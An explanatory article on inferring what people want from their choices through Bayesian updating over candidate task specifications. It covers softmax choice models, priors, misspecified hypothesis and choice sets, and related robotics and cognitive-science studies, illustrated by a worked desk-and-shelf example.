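# Inferring what a person wants from their choices by Bayesian updating over candidate task specifications

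## What is inferred, and how one choice changes a belief

Preference inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from their choices. It comes up whenever a system, such as a household robot or a route planner, helps someone without full instructions. The Bayesian approach lists precise statements of what the person might want and gives each a probability. After every choice, the system revises those probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Economists, computer scientists and cognitive scientists separately developed much the same model of how wants lead to choices.

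We infer what people want because they can rarely write it down in full. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, argues that thinking hard is unlikely to be enough to write a good specification, because even small errors can lead to bad results. Even ordinary chores are hard to specify. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning work, repeat an older example: nobody knows quite what a robot should maximise to clean a table or scramble an egg. The instruction "clean the table", for example, leaves open whether a half-finished jigsaw counts as mess.

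Choices are easier to obtain than complete instructions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observe that people constantly reveal information about what they want. A robot can learn from a person who pushes it aside or switches it off. It can even learn from a neat row of shoes by the front door, since somebody must have made the effort to line them up.

Suppose a person has a cluttered desk and a broken shelf, and time to deal with only one of them. The person clears the desk. An observer should now raise the probability that this person cares more about the desk than the shelf, but still has to work out by how much.

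### Which task, and how

People care about which task gets done and how. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for adjusting how hard a robot presses on things, distinguishes the two. A task is what the robot should do, such as pushing a door, and a style is how it should do it, such as slowly or forcefully.

Misjudging the strength of a "how" preference can make the task fail. *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* describes a traveller who must get to the airport and would rather take a taxi than drive. When no taxi is available, a planning program that treats the taxi as a preference has the traveller drive, while one that treats it as a requirement finds no plan that reaches the airport.

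The distinction between task and manner is useful for describing people, but the same mathematics can handle both. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, study planning with optional goals that add value when met. The planner has to choose which goals to pursue and find a low-cost way of reaching them. Keyder and Geffner show that ordinary planning with action costs can express both parts of this problem. Similarly, in inference, a specification that assigns a value to each complete course of action covers both the task and the manner.

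*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) learns which tasks a user wants help with, whereas most work on personal robots has learned how to do them. The system compares the physical and mental demands of the tasks a user does alone with those of the tasks the user hands over. When a university receptionist says only "assist the student", the robot suggests walking the student to the washroom, because this receptionist tends to ask for help when a job involves walking.

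When a person does a job themselves, that system treats it as evidence that they don't want help with the job, which is different from not caring about it. The desk example has the same ambiguity. A person who clears the desk may care more about the desk than the shelf, and for that reason may prefer that a robot leave the desk alone and mend the shelf. The two candidates in the example specify only which job matters more. If a system also needs to infer who should do the job, its candidates must specify that too.

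### Bayes' rule and the softmax choice rule

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the person wants. It can be a reward function (a rule that scores how good each course of action is), a goal, a rule that a course of events satisfies or violates, or a ranking of tasks. The *candidate set* contains the specifications the system treats as possible, and the system's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to them. The belief before a choice is the *prior*, and the belief after it is the *posterior*. The *likelihood* is the probability that a person with a given specification would make the observed choice.

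Bayes' rule ties these together. For each candidate specification s,

P(s | choice) = P(choice | s) × P(s) ÷ [the sum of P(choice | s′) × P(s′) over all candidates s′]

The numerator is likelihood times prior. The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The rule needs a likelihood, and a likelihood needs some account of how people choose. The simplest account is that people always take the best option. It is too brittle: one slip by the person would rule out the true specification for good. Most work in this area therefore uses the *softmax choice rule*, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are more probable but worse ones remain possible:

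P(option | s) = exp(β × value of the option under s) ÷ [the sum of exp(β × value under s) over all options in the choice set]

The *choice set* contains the options the person was choosing between. The *rationality parameter* β expresses how reliably the person picks the better one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which uses α for β, describes a value of 0 as random choice and an infinite value as perfect maximising. When β is infinite, the probabilities become hard constraints. Jeon and colleagues show that the only specifications that remain are those under which the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative.

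The rule uses an exponential rather than some other rising curve partly for convenience, but Jeon and colleagues also offer a derivation. If we assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average margin, the distribution that adds the least further information (the one with maximum entropy) is the softmax. A wider margin gives a lower β. This is a reason to use the rule when we know little about a person's mistakes, but it does not show that people's mistakes follow it.

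β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the values. Doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities where they were. A statement such as "this person has a β of 4" is therefore incomplete until someone says what a difference of 1 in value amounts to.

### The desk and the shelf

The system holds two candidate specifications, "desk matters more" and "shelf matters more". Under each, the preferred job is worth 1 and the other job is worth 0.5. The prior is 50:50 and β is 4.

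If the desk matters more, the desk gets a weight of exp(4 × 1) = 54.6 and the shelf a weight of exp(4 × 0.5) = 7.4. The probability of choosing the desk is then 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 7.4) = 0.88. If the shelf matters more, the weights swap and that probability is 0.12.

The person clears the desk. Likelihood times prior is 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44 for "desk matters more" and 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 for "shelf matters more". Dividing the first product by their sum gives 0.44 ÷ 0.50 = 0.88. This one choice raises the belief in "desk matters more" from 0.50 to 0.88.

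The posterior equals the likelihood here only because the prior was even and the probabilities of this choice under the two candidates sum to 1. If the system had started with a probability of 0.20 on "desk matters more", perhaps because the person had complained about the shelf all week, the same choice would have raised it to 0.65.

Repeated choices are easier to follow using odds, which are the probability of one candidate divided by the probability of the other. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods, here exp(4 × 0.5), or 7.4. The first desk choice takes the odds from 1 to 7.4. A second desk choice, on another day when both jobs need doing, raises them to 54.6, which is a belief of 0.98. If the person mends the shelf on the second day instead, the system divides the odds by 7.4, which returns them to 1.

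The second factor is as large as the first only if the two choices are independent given the specification. If someone clears the desk on Tuesday merely because they did so on Monday, the second choice gives the observer little new evidence, and the formula will overcount it.

The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on β. The person makes the same choice in every row below, and only their assumed reliability differs.

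| β | Factor on the odds per desk choice | Belief after one desk choice | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 148 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

A choice is informative only to the extent that the candidates assign it different probabilities. If the person makes coffee first, and both candidates make that equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the belief doesn't change. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) applies this idea to a robot that starts with equal probabilities on all of a person's possible goals and updates them after each action. The robot also computes the situations in which people with different goals would act most differently, because actions in those situations best distinguish the goals.

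### Where the method came from

The choice rule predates its use in machines. Rawat and Rust trace its history in economics to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on random utility, which models someone whose behaviour looks partly random to an outsider, and to Rust's 1987 extension to decisions that unfold over time. Economists wanted to infer preferences so they could predict what people would do under untried policies.

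In machine learning, the starting point was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a given reward as it can. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the problem by inferring the reward from good behaviour. They found that a large set of reward functions can all make the observed behaviour optimal, which they call degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them, since no behaviour can then do better than any other. They picked the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives, which yields a single answer.

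In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) conclude that only a probability distribution can represent what an observer knows about the reward. They give an example with four states in which at least three quite different rewards would explain the expert's behaviour. Their likelihood is the exponential one above, with a parameter for the observer's confidence in the expert, so it allows for mistakes. They also prove that, when the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method amounts to reporting the most probable reward under one particular, unstated prior. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian version came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm, though the "experts" were imperfect programs rather than people.

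Cognitive scientists had meanwhile proposed the same calculation as a theory of how people infer what others want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, gave a first version, and *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) tested a fuller one. In its first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot, which they took to be an alien, move through a maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway and the participants rated how likely each goal was. A Bayesian model in which the dot's goal could change along the way fit these ratings best, and did better than a simple heuristic based only on the latest move.

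When the wall in the maze had a gap and the dot went around the wall anyway, participants judged the goal that the gap would have led to as less likely, reasoning from the route the dot had not taken.

This is good evidence that people infer goals in roughly the Bayesian way, at least in simple mazes. It doesn't show that their inferences are correct, because Baker and colleagues scored their models against participants' judgments, and the dot has no actual goals to check those judgments against.

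Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* applied the uncertainty to the machine's own objective. According to LessWrong's *value learning* page, Dewey feared that an agent built to maximise a fixed reward would drift away from what people value. He proposed an agent that considers all possible utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes), weighted by their Bayesian probabilities. Ng and Russell inferred a reward to learn about somebody else, but Dewey's agent acts on its own belief, so an error in that belief leads it to act wrongly.

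The approach has since been applied well beyond mazes. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### The decisions behind the number

The figure of 0.88 depends on decisions made before the person touched the desk. The first is which candidates to list and what prior to give each one. If the person cares about neither job and is only putting off a phone call, both candidates are false, but the update still assigns 0.88 to one of them.

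The calculation also assumed that the person had two options, but they may not have noticed that the shelf was broken. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who has to guess the options may guess wrong and so learn the wrong reward. The values must also account for how easy each option is for the person, since someone who owns no drill will clear the desk however much the shelf matters. Specifications that are either satisfied or violated need a similar adjustment, because random actions would satisfy some of them most of the time. The calculation can be done by hand for two candidates, but the system usually has to approximate it for a continuous range of reward functions.

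The remaining decisions concern the person. Softmax treats every mistake as random noise, but many mistakes are not random. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. People who know that a system is watching may also make choices to mislead it or to teach it, and researchers model the teaching case as an assistance game. The system's own actions can also change what people choose. Finally, somebody has to decide whether a belief of 0.88 is enough for the system to start work on the desk or whether it should ask first.

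## Writing down the candidate specifications and the prior

Bayes' rule only moves probability between the candidates on the list, so the system cannot learn a specification that the list leaves out. Whoever writes the list also chooses the form of the candidates, and that form determines which wants the system can represent and how much computation it needs.

### Forms a candidate can take

A common choice is to score a course of action by a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which presents a way for robots to query people about unclear preferences, writes the reward of a situation s as w·φ(s), the sum of each feature in φ(s) times its weight in w. The reward of a course of action is the total over the situations it passes through. The running example needs only two features, whether the desk is clear and whether the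 shelf is mended, each counted as 0 or 1 at the end of the day. "Desk matters more" becomes the weights (1, 0.5) and "shelf matters more" becomes (0.5, 1). The same form covers every degree of preference in between, including (0.75, 0.75) for someone who cares about both equally.

Weights can only express preferences about what the features measure, and rewards that add up moment by moment are poorly suited to preferences that depend on the past. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such rewards cannot easily express a wish to keep a promise, unless each situation records what the person promised. The number of candidates also grows quickly with the number of features. With ten possible values for each weight, three features give 1,000 candidates and ten give 10 billion.

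A goal is a simpler specification. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, define a goal as the set of situations that satisfy it, with a reward of 1 inside the set and 0 outside. "The desk is bare" is the set of all arrangements of the room with nothing on the desk. Goals are easy to check, but a half-cleared desk earns no reward, and a single goal can't express that one job matters more than another. A designer also can't list every possible goal. Five yes-or-no facts about a room allow 32 situations, and any subset of those could be the goal, which makes about 4.3 billion candidates.

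Formulas in temporal logic describe how events should unfold. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment, and "eventually" requires it to hold at some moment. "A since B" is true now if B happened at some point and A has held from then until now. A person with a half-finished jigsaw on the desk might want "eventually the desk is clear, and always the jigsaw is intact". Someone else might want the desk to have stayed clear since the guests arrived. A formula can therefore rule out a course of action that ends well but breaks something on the way, so the system has to check it against the whole course of events. A plain formula is either satisfied or violated, so it can't express how strongly a person prefers something.

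A ranking records which outcomes a person prefers, but not by how much. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) introduced the *preference automaton* to represent such rankings. In its example, Bob has a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids on a limited battery. Bob most wants the bee to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other kind. The worst outcomes are no flowers, only daisies, or only orchids. In between are tulips alone, and two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids. Bob doesn't rank either of these above the other.

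The automaton is a diagram of states. It starts in one state and moves to the next whenever an event occurs, such as the bee pollinating the tulips. Every state has a rank, and a separate chart shows which ranks are better than others. To compare two courses of events, the system runs both through the automaton and compares the ranks of the states where they end. Either one course is better, or they are equally good, or the person doesn't rank them against each other. The desk example needs four states: neither job done, only the desk done, only the shelf done, and both done.

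A weighted sum can't leave two outcomes unranked, because any two numbers can be compared. Rahmani and colleagues give two reasons why a ranking might need such gaps: the system may lack information when it has to act, or the outcomes may have no common standard of comparison. The gaps complicate planning. To handle them, they turn the ranking into one objective per outcome, which is to maximise the chance of a result at least as good as that outcome. Often no single plan is best on every objective, so the planner returns a set of plans that no other plan beats, and something else has to choose between them.

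Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, infer the automaton from comparisons between sequences of events. They prove that deciding whether any automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no efficient method can handle every case unless P = NP. Their method starts with a separate state for every prefix of every recorded sequence, then tries to merge states, rejecting any merge that would give one state two different ranks. If the comparisons cover every transition, distinguish all the states and determine the order of the ranks, the method recovers the true automaton in time that grows with the cube of the size of the data.

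In one test on the bee example, Rahmani and Fu generated 200 random sequences and compared each with half of the others. The method found the right automaton in nine trials out of ten and took under a second. But each trial used at least 10,000 comparisons, all generated without error from the true ranking, and no person would answer that many questions. The method also returns one automaton instead of a belief over several. A designer who wanted automata as candidates would still need a likelihood, and the softmax rule has no values for two outcomes that the person doesn't rank.

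### Candidates proposed by a language model

For open-ended requests, nobody can write the list in advance. In Ma and colleagues' GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"), a language model writes it during the conversation. A user who asks for cake ingredients may later add that the cake is vanilla and for 12 people, and then rule out dairy. After each round, the model proposes new sets of goals, including goals the user has only implied, and removes those that no longer fit.

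One version of GOOD ranks the remaining sets by repeatedly prompting the model to pick the likelier of two, given the conversation. The chosen set gets two win points and the other gets two loss points, with smaller awards for ties. A set's score is its win points divided by its total points, so 8 win points and 2 loss points give 0.8. GOOD treats a set as likely only if its score is high and the score's variance is low. The scores don't quite form a Bayesian belief, because they need not add up to 1 across the candidates.

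Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions, with answers standing in for goals. When the 20 candidates always included the correct answer, pairwise ranking put it first every time, while prompting a model for the most likely candidate or for probabilities succeeded 56 to 63% of the time. They then had a model generate ten candidates, which might not include the correct answer. Pairwise ranking's success rate fell to 33%, about the same as that of the simpler methods.

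Further tests of GOOD used full conversations about grocery shopping, household chores for a simulated robot, and programming. At least one version of GOOD matched or beat systems that kept no list of goals, at a modestly higher cost. Language models played the users and graded the results. On a small sample, their grades correlated with human raters' grades at 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot chores.

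GOOD uses only the conversation. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a method that uses both the conversation and the person's actions. If a person asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and then fetches oats and fruit, a language model lists goals that fit both, such as fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait, and scores each one. The robot plans a few steps ahead, picks the action that best supports the goals that are still plausible, and sometimes asks a question.

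Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions. In each, a cook who never made mistakes prepared one of 30 recipes, and the robot had no list of the recipes. The table shows the average number of unnecessary steps per session and how often the robot's top guess was right.

| Method | Unnecessary steps | Top guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56.4% |
| Actions alone | 11.8 | 49.8% |
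| GOOD | 13.4 | 56.7% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.9 | 57.5% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75.2% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 78.9% |

Without questions, BALI's top guess was hardly better than GOOD's, but BALI wasted far fewer steps and had the right recipe among its top three guesses 98% of the time, against 90% for GOOD. The improvement in the top guess came almost entirely from asking roughly two questions per session. Giving the robot the complete list of 30 recipes still helped, reducing the steps wasted by the small model with questions from 4.1 to 1.6. There is little evidence from outside the simulator. Ghose and colleagues ran three real trials with members of their research group, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computing per step.

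### Setting the prior

Without other information, a designer can give every candidate the same prior probability. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses equal priors for a robot arm that learns from demonstrations. Equal priors aren't neutral, though, because they depend on how the designer divides up the candidates. If the designer splits "desk matters more" into two candidates, one for people who want a bare desk and one for people who want neat piles, the total prior probability that the desk matters more rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

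A system that already has an estimate can use it to set the prior. For a robot that people correct by pushing it, Bobu and colleagues use a bell curve centred on the current weights, which limits how far a single push can move the estimate. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes a robot that corrects its belief for features the earlier teaching left unclear, then uses the corrected belief as the prior for its questions. A prior can also depend on how much effort each goal would take the person to achieve.

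Equal probabilities work poorly for formulas, because most possible formulas are long and nearly all the weight would go to complicated specifications. A common remedy is to favour short formulas, for example by halving the prior for every extra symbol. "Eventually the desk is clear" has two symbols ("eventually" and the condition). The clause "and always the jigsaw is intact" adds three more ("and", "always" and the second condition), so the shorter formula starts out eight times as probable. Evidence can quickly overturn that advantage, since one desk choice in the running example multiplied the odds by 7.4. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses the extreme version, the Solomonoff prior, which covers every computer program and favours short ones.

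Favouring short specifications guards against candidates that merely copy the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The shopper may prefer apples, or may have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else. The second explanation fits the data perfectly but is useless for prediction, and it takes longer to write down with every purchase. But they doubt that simplicity is enough, partly because it can't separate what people want from the errors they make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer to favour specifications, and ways of deciding, that a person with limited time and memory could actually use.

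### When the true specification is missing

A specification that isn't on the list of candidates has a prior probability of zero. Multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero, so no amount of evidence can raise its probability.

Suppose the person cares equally about the desk and the shelf and picks each half the time. The system still considers only its two candidates, with β = 4. Each desk choice adds 2 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of "desk matters more", and each shelf choice subtracts 2. After 25 choices, the log-odds are twice the difference between the number of desk choices and the number of shelf choices.

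Since 25 is odd, the two counts can't be equal. With probability 0.31 they differ by exactly 1, and the system assigns 88% probability to one candidate. With probability 0.69 they differ by 3 or more, so the log-odds are at least 6 in one direction and the system assigns more than 99.7% probability to a false candidate. Chance determines which candidate it favors. More data makes the overconfidence worse. After 100 choices the counts differ by about 8 on average, and a difference of 8 gives one candidate a probability of 0.9999999. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) contains nearly the same example, in which the true probability is 50% and the model allows only 20% or 80%.

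Berk's 1966 result, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) restates, is that the posterior concentrates in the long run on the candidate closest to the truth. The closest candidate is the one with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average amount by which an observation's true log probability exceeds its log probability under the candidate. If a single candidate is closest, belief in it tends to 1. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) sets this out for finite candidate sets, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for infinite ones.

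Suppose someone picks the desk 60% of the time. "Desk matters more" predicts 88%, a divergence of 0.25 from the person's actual choices, while "shelf matters more" predicts 12%, a divergence of 0.65. The probability of "desk matters more" therefore goes to 1, even though that specification overstates the strength of the preference and gets only its direction right.

The indifferent person is at distance 0.43 from both candidates. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) gives a version of Berk's result that covers such ties. It shows that the posterior concentrates on the set of closest candidates, but doesn't determine how belief divides within that set. In this example, over a long enough run, belief keeps swinging between near-certainty in one candidate and near-certainty in the other. MIRI lists such endless oscillation among the problems that can arise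 when the truth is not among the hypotheses.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) shows how to interpret the posterior when every candidate is false: it is the best available belief for someone who wants to predict the observations well, as scored by log probability, without moving far from the prior. But a belief of 0.997 then reflects how well one candidate predicts compared with the others, and is no longer a reasonable estimate of the chance that it is true. The standard theory also has no step for adding a candidate later, even when the existing ones look wrong. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* examines Bayesian learners that can add them.

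### Noticing that no candidate fits

The indifferent person's split of 14 to 11 should look odd, since someone for whom the desk matters more would pick it about 22 times in 25. The calculation doesn't reflect this because β is fixed and Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another.

Bobu and colleagues have their robot infer β along with the specification, by keeping a joint belief over both. When a person's behaviour looks rational under one specification, that specification gains probability together with high values of β. When the behaviour looks irrational under every specification, probability shifts to low values of β for all of them, and the robot treats this as a sign that something is missing from its candidate set.

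Suppose the desk system initially gives equal probability to a β of 4 and a β of 0. After 14 desk choices and 11 shelf choices, the odds are about 5,000 to 1 in favour of 0. The probability of "desk matters more" stays at about 0.50, whereas fixing β at 4 would have raised it to 0.9975. The test still can't distinguish indifference from carelessness, because both would produce the same choices.

In Bobu and colleagues' first experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidate specifications were weights on efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the task was to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right specification. When people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of these features measured, the robot's belief spread over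 all the candidates at the lowest values of β.

In a later study, 12 people corrected the robot's movements by hand. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its movements significantly closer to the intended ones than using a fixed β did. The two methods did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature.

The test fails when a listed feature explains behaviour that was about something else. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also kept the cup well clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Confidence can also be too low when the right candidate is present. By the robot's measure, the best way to keep a cup near the table is to lower it immediately and then move it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, so the robot's confidence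 was low after one demonstration, although all 12 together pointed to the right answer. Bobu and colleagues expect missed warnings to become more common as candidate sets grow, because almost any single input will then fit some candidate.

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) uses a different warning sign when the candidates form a continuous region. If the truth lies outside the region, successive corrections push the estimate to the region's boundary. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for listed features that the demonstrations leave unclear. People tend to keep a feature steady across demonstrations when they are optimising it, so wide variation suggests that they haven't properly shown what they want. The robot then describes the feature in plain language and asks for a new demonstration. This helps with neglected features, but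 not with ones that nobody listed.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to representing people's values as preferences. They call the concept of a preference thin because it orders options but leaves out the reasons for the order. Someone may clear the desk because guests are coming or because they need room to work. Both reasons produce the same ranking today, but the rankings may differ if the guests cancel. They argue that people construct preferences from values such as health, beauty and honesty, and sometimes cannot put those values on a common scale. They would model a decision as evaluating the options by each value separately, combining the evaluations where possible, and then choosing.

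De Font-Reaulx (2025) makes a similar complaint about utility functions in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* but keeps Bayesian inference. A utility function can record that Miriam values both getting a flu vaccination and not having flu, but not that she values one because of the other. A system that sees her get vaccinated might therefore infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. De Font-Reaulx instead computes an outcome's value as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam, staying well is worth 0, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. Vaccination is then worth 2, or nothing if she is already immune. A system with this structure can also predict preferences a person has never shown, such as not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom.

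The candidate specifications can include the person's reasons. For example, "clear the desk for guests" and "clear the desk for work" can be separate candidates, and a choice on a day without guests may distinguish them. But this makes the list longer, and the current choice can't distinguish candidates that differ only in their reasons. When values have no common scale, a preference automaton can leave outcomes unranked.

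The defender can also point out that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Choosing between a desk and a shelf is probably such a task. For a general-purpose assistant, they would replace preferences as the target with standards for what a good assistant does, so adding more candidate preferences doesn't answer their objection.

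## Deciding which options the person was choosing between

The denominator of the softmax rule adds up the weights of every option in the choice set, so the evidence a choice provides depends on which options the person turned down. The running example assumed the options were the desk and the shelf. Suppose instead that the person never noticed the broken shelf and was deciding whether to clear the desk or do nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0 under both candidates, so its weight is exp(0) = 1.

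If the desk matters more, the probability of clearing it rather than doing nothing is now 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 1) = 0.98. If the shelf matters more, clearing the desk is also better than doing nothing, and the probability is 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 1) = 0.88. The choice is likely under both candidates, so observing it raises the belief in "desk matters more" only from 0.50 to 0.53. The same choice raised it to 0.88 when the shelf was the alternative. If clearing the desk had been the only option, both probabilities would be 1 and the belief would stay at 0.50.

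### How people weigh rejected options

People seem to reason about rejected options in much the same way. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, asked 85 students to rank 47 choices. One group judged how strongly each choice suggested that somebody liked a particular candy, X, and the other judged how well somebody tolerated a particular electric shock. Taking X over four other single candies is strong evidence of liking X, but taking a bag of X and three other candies over a bag with one candy is weak evidence, because most people would take the bigger bag anyway.

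Jern and colleagues did not fit their Bayesian softmax model to the rankings, but its predictions correlated with the average ranking at 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks. They also tried a simpler model that used only the probability of the choice if the person liked X best. Its correlation for candies was −0.51. That model treats choosing X over one alternative as stronger evidence than choosing X over two, because any one option is less likely to be chosen when there are more of them. It leaves out the overall probability of the choice, averaged over everything the person might have preferred.

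In a second experiment, 160 people judged which of two choosers liked a candy, X, more. In one pair, Lee takes a bag containing X and A and turns down two other bags of two candies. Rachel takes X alone and turns down two single candies. Lee has rejected more candies, but he might have chosen his bag for A. A 1974 study that relied on those two rules of thumb couldn't predict which would matter more. The Bayesian model slightly favours Rachel as the one who likes X more, and so did the participants. Their average judgment went in the direction the model predicted in all eight pairs. Like Baker and colleagues' maze study, the experiments don't test whether these inferences are correct.

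### Choice sets and grounding functions

Much of what people do around a robot doesn't look like a choice between courses of action. Jeon and colleagues apply the softmax rule to this behaviour by adding a *grounding function*, which maps each option in the choice set to the course of action it would bring about, or to a probability distribution over several. The only change to the rule is that an option's value is now the expected value of what it brings about. They call behaviour that fits this rule a *reward-rational choice*. To apply the rule, a designer has to write down the choice set and the grounding function for each kind of behaviour.

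The easiest case is a comparison. The robot shows the person two plans, one for clearing the desk and one for mending the shelf, and asks which is better. The choice set contains those two plans, and the grounding function maps each plan to itself. The robot knows the choice set for certain because it wrote the question.

In a demonstration, the person clears the desk to show the robot how to do it. The grounding function again changes nothing, but the choice set is now every course of action the person could have demonstrated, which the system has to guess. The larger set also makes the demonstration more informative. In Jeon and colleagues' example of a grid with a rug, a choice between two routes to the same goal reveals only whether the person minds the robot crossing the rug. A demonstrated route also reveals that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, since they could have led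 it somewhere else.

Suppose the robot's arm is moving over the jigsaw towards the desk, and the person corrects it by pushing it aside. The choice set is every push the person could have made at that moment. The grounding function has to turn the push into a course of action. It keeps the start and end of the robot's planned path and bends the rest smoothly through the point to which the person pushed the arm. The system compares the value of this path with the values of the paths that other pushes would have produced. All of these paths end in the same place, so the push gives no evidence about whether the robot should have been heading there.

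The last case is a room that somebody has left. The robot comes in and finds the desk bare and the shelf still broken. The options are the states in which the person could have left the room, and the grounding function maps each state to the courses of action that would have ended in it. The idea comes from Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, who use a slightly different formula. They add up the probabilities of all the pasts that lead to the observed state:

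P(state | s) = the sum of P(past | s) over every past that ends in that state

This requires knowing something about how the room started and what changes by itself. If the desk was already bare before the person arrived, finding it bare is no evidence that they wanted it that way.

In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, a robot found an unbroken vase in the middle of a room that someone had been crossing. It inferred that the person had been avoiding the vase, and went around it too. In another, it found apples in a basket near some trees and started picking more. The method fails when the person would not have caused the damage even if they didn't care about it. When the robot knew where the person had started, and the vase stood far from any sensible route to their goal, the intact vase was no evidence that they cared about it, so the robot broke it on the way to its own goal.

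Someone who can either push a robot or switch it off is also choosing between kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues simulated a case in which every available push would have sent the robot through lava, so the person switched it off. A robot that took the unused pushes into account became more confident that lava was bad. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed a deliberate choice performed worse.

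### What happens when the choice set is wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet. The shop also sells a cheaper, larger packet, but it looks dull and the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

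Buyers in real markets often overlook options. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues studied the deductibles (the part of a claim the customer pays) that households chose for car insurance in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019). Under their model, more than three in four households must have considered only some of the available deductibles, because no preferences over the full list would explain what they chose.

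Freedman and colleagues classify wrong choice sets by how the options the robot assumes overlap with those the person really had, and by whether the person had access to the best option in the two sets combined. They simulated five combinations of these criteria in four 20 × 20 gridworlds, where the robot had to infer how much the person cared about avoiding lava and about route length. For each combination, they drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route in their own set.

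*Regret* here is the value lost by acting on the belief inferred from the wrong choice set instead of the right one. It is negative when the mistake helps.

| Class | Options the robot assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret | Usual effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| A2 | All of the person's, plus others | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
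| A3 | Some of the person's, plus others | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| B2 | All of the person's, plus others | No | 0.228 | Too low |
| B3 | Some of the person's, plus others | No | 2.059 | Varies |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so most mistakes did not make the robot's behaviour worse. The averages for A1 and A2 mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, X and Y. If X is the true set and the robot assumes Y, the regret is the return from assuming X minus the return from assuming Y. If Y is the true set and the robot assumes X, the regret has the same size but the opposite sign. The expected regret is therefore zero when the two situations are equally likely.

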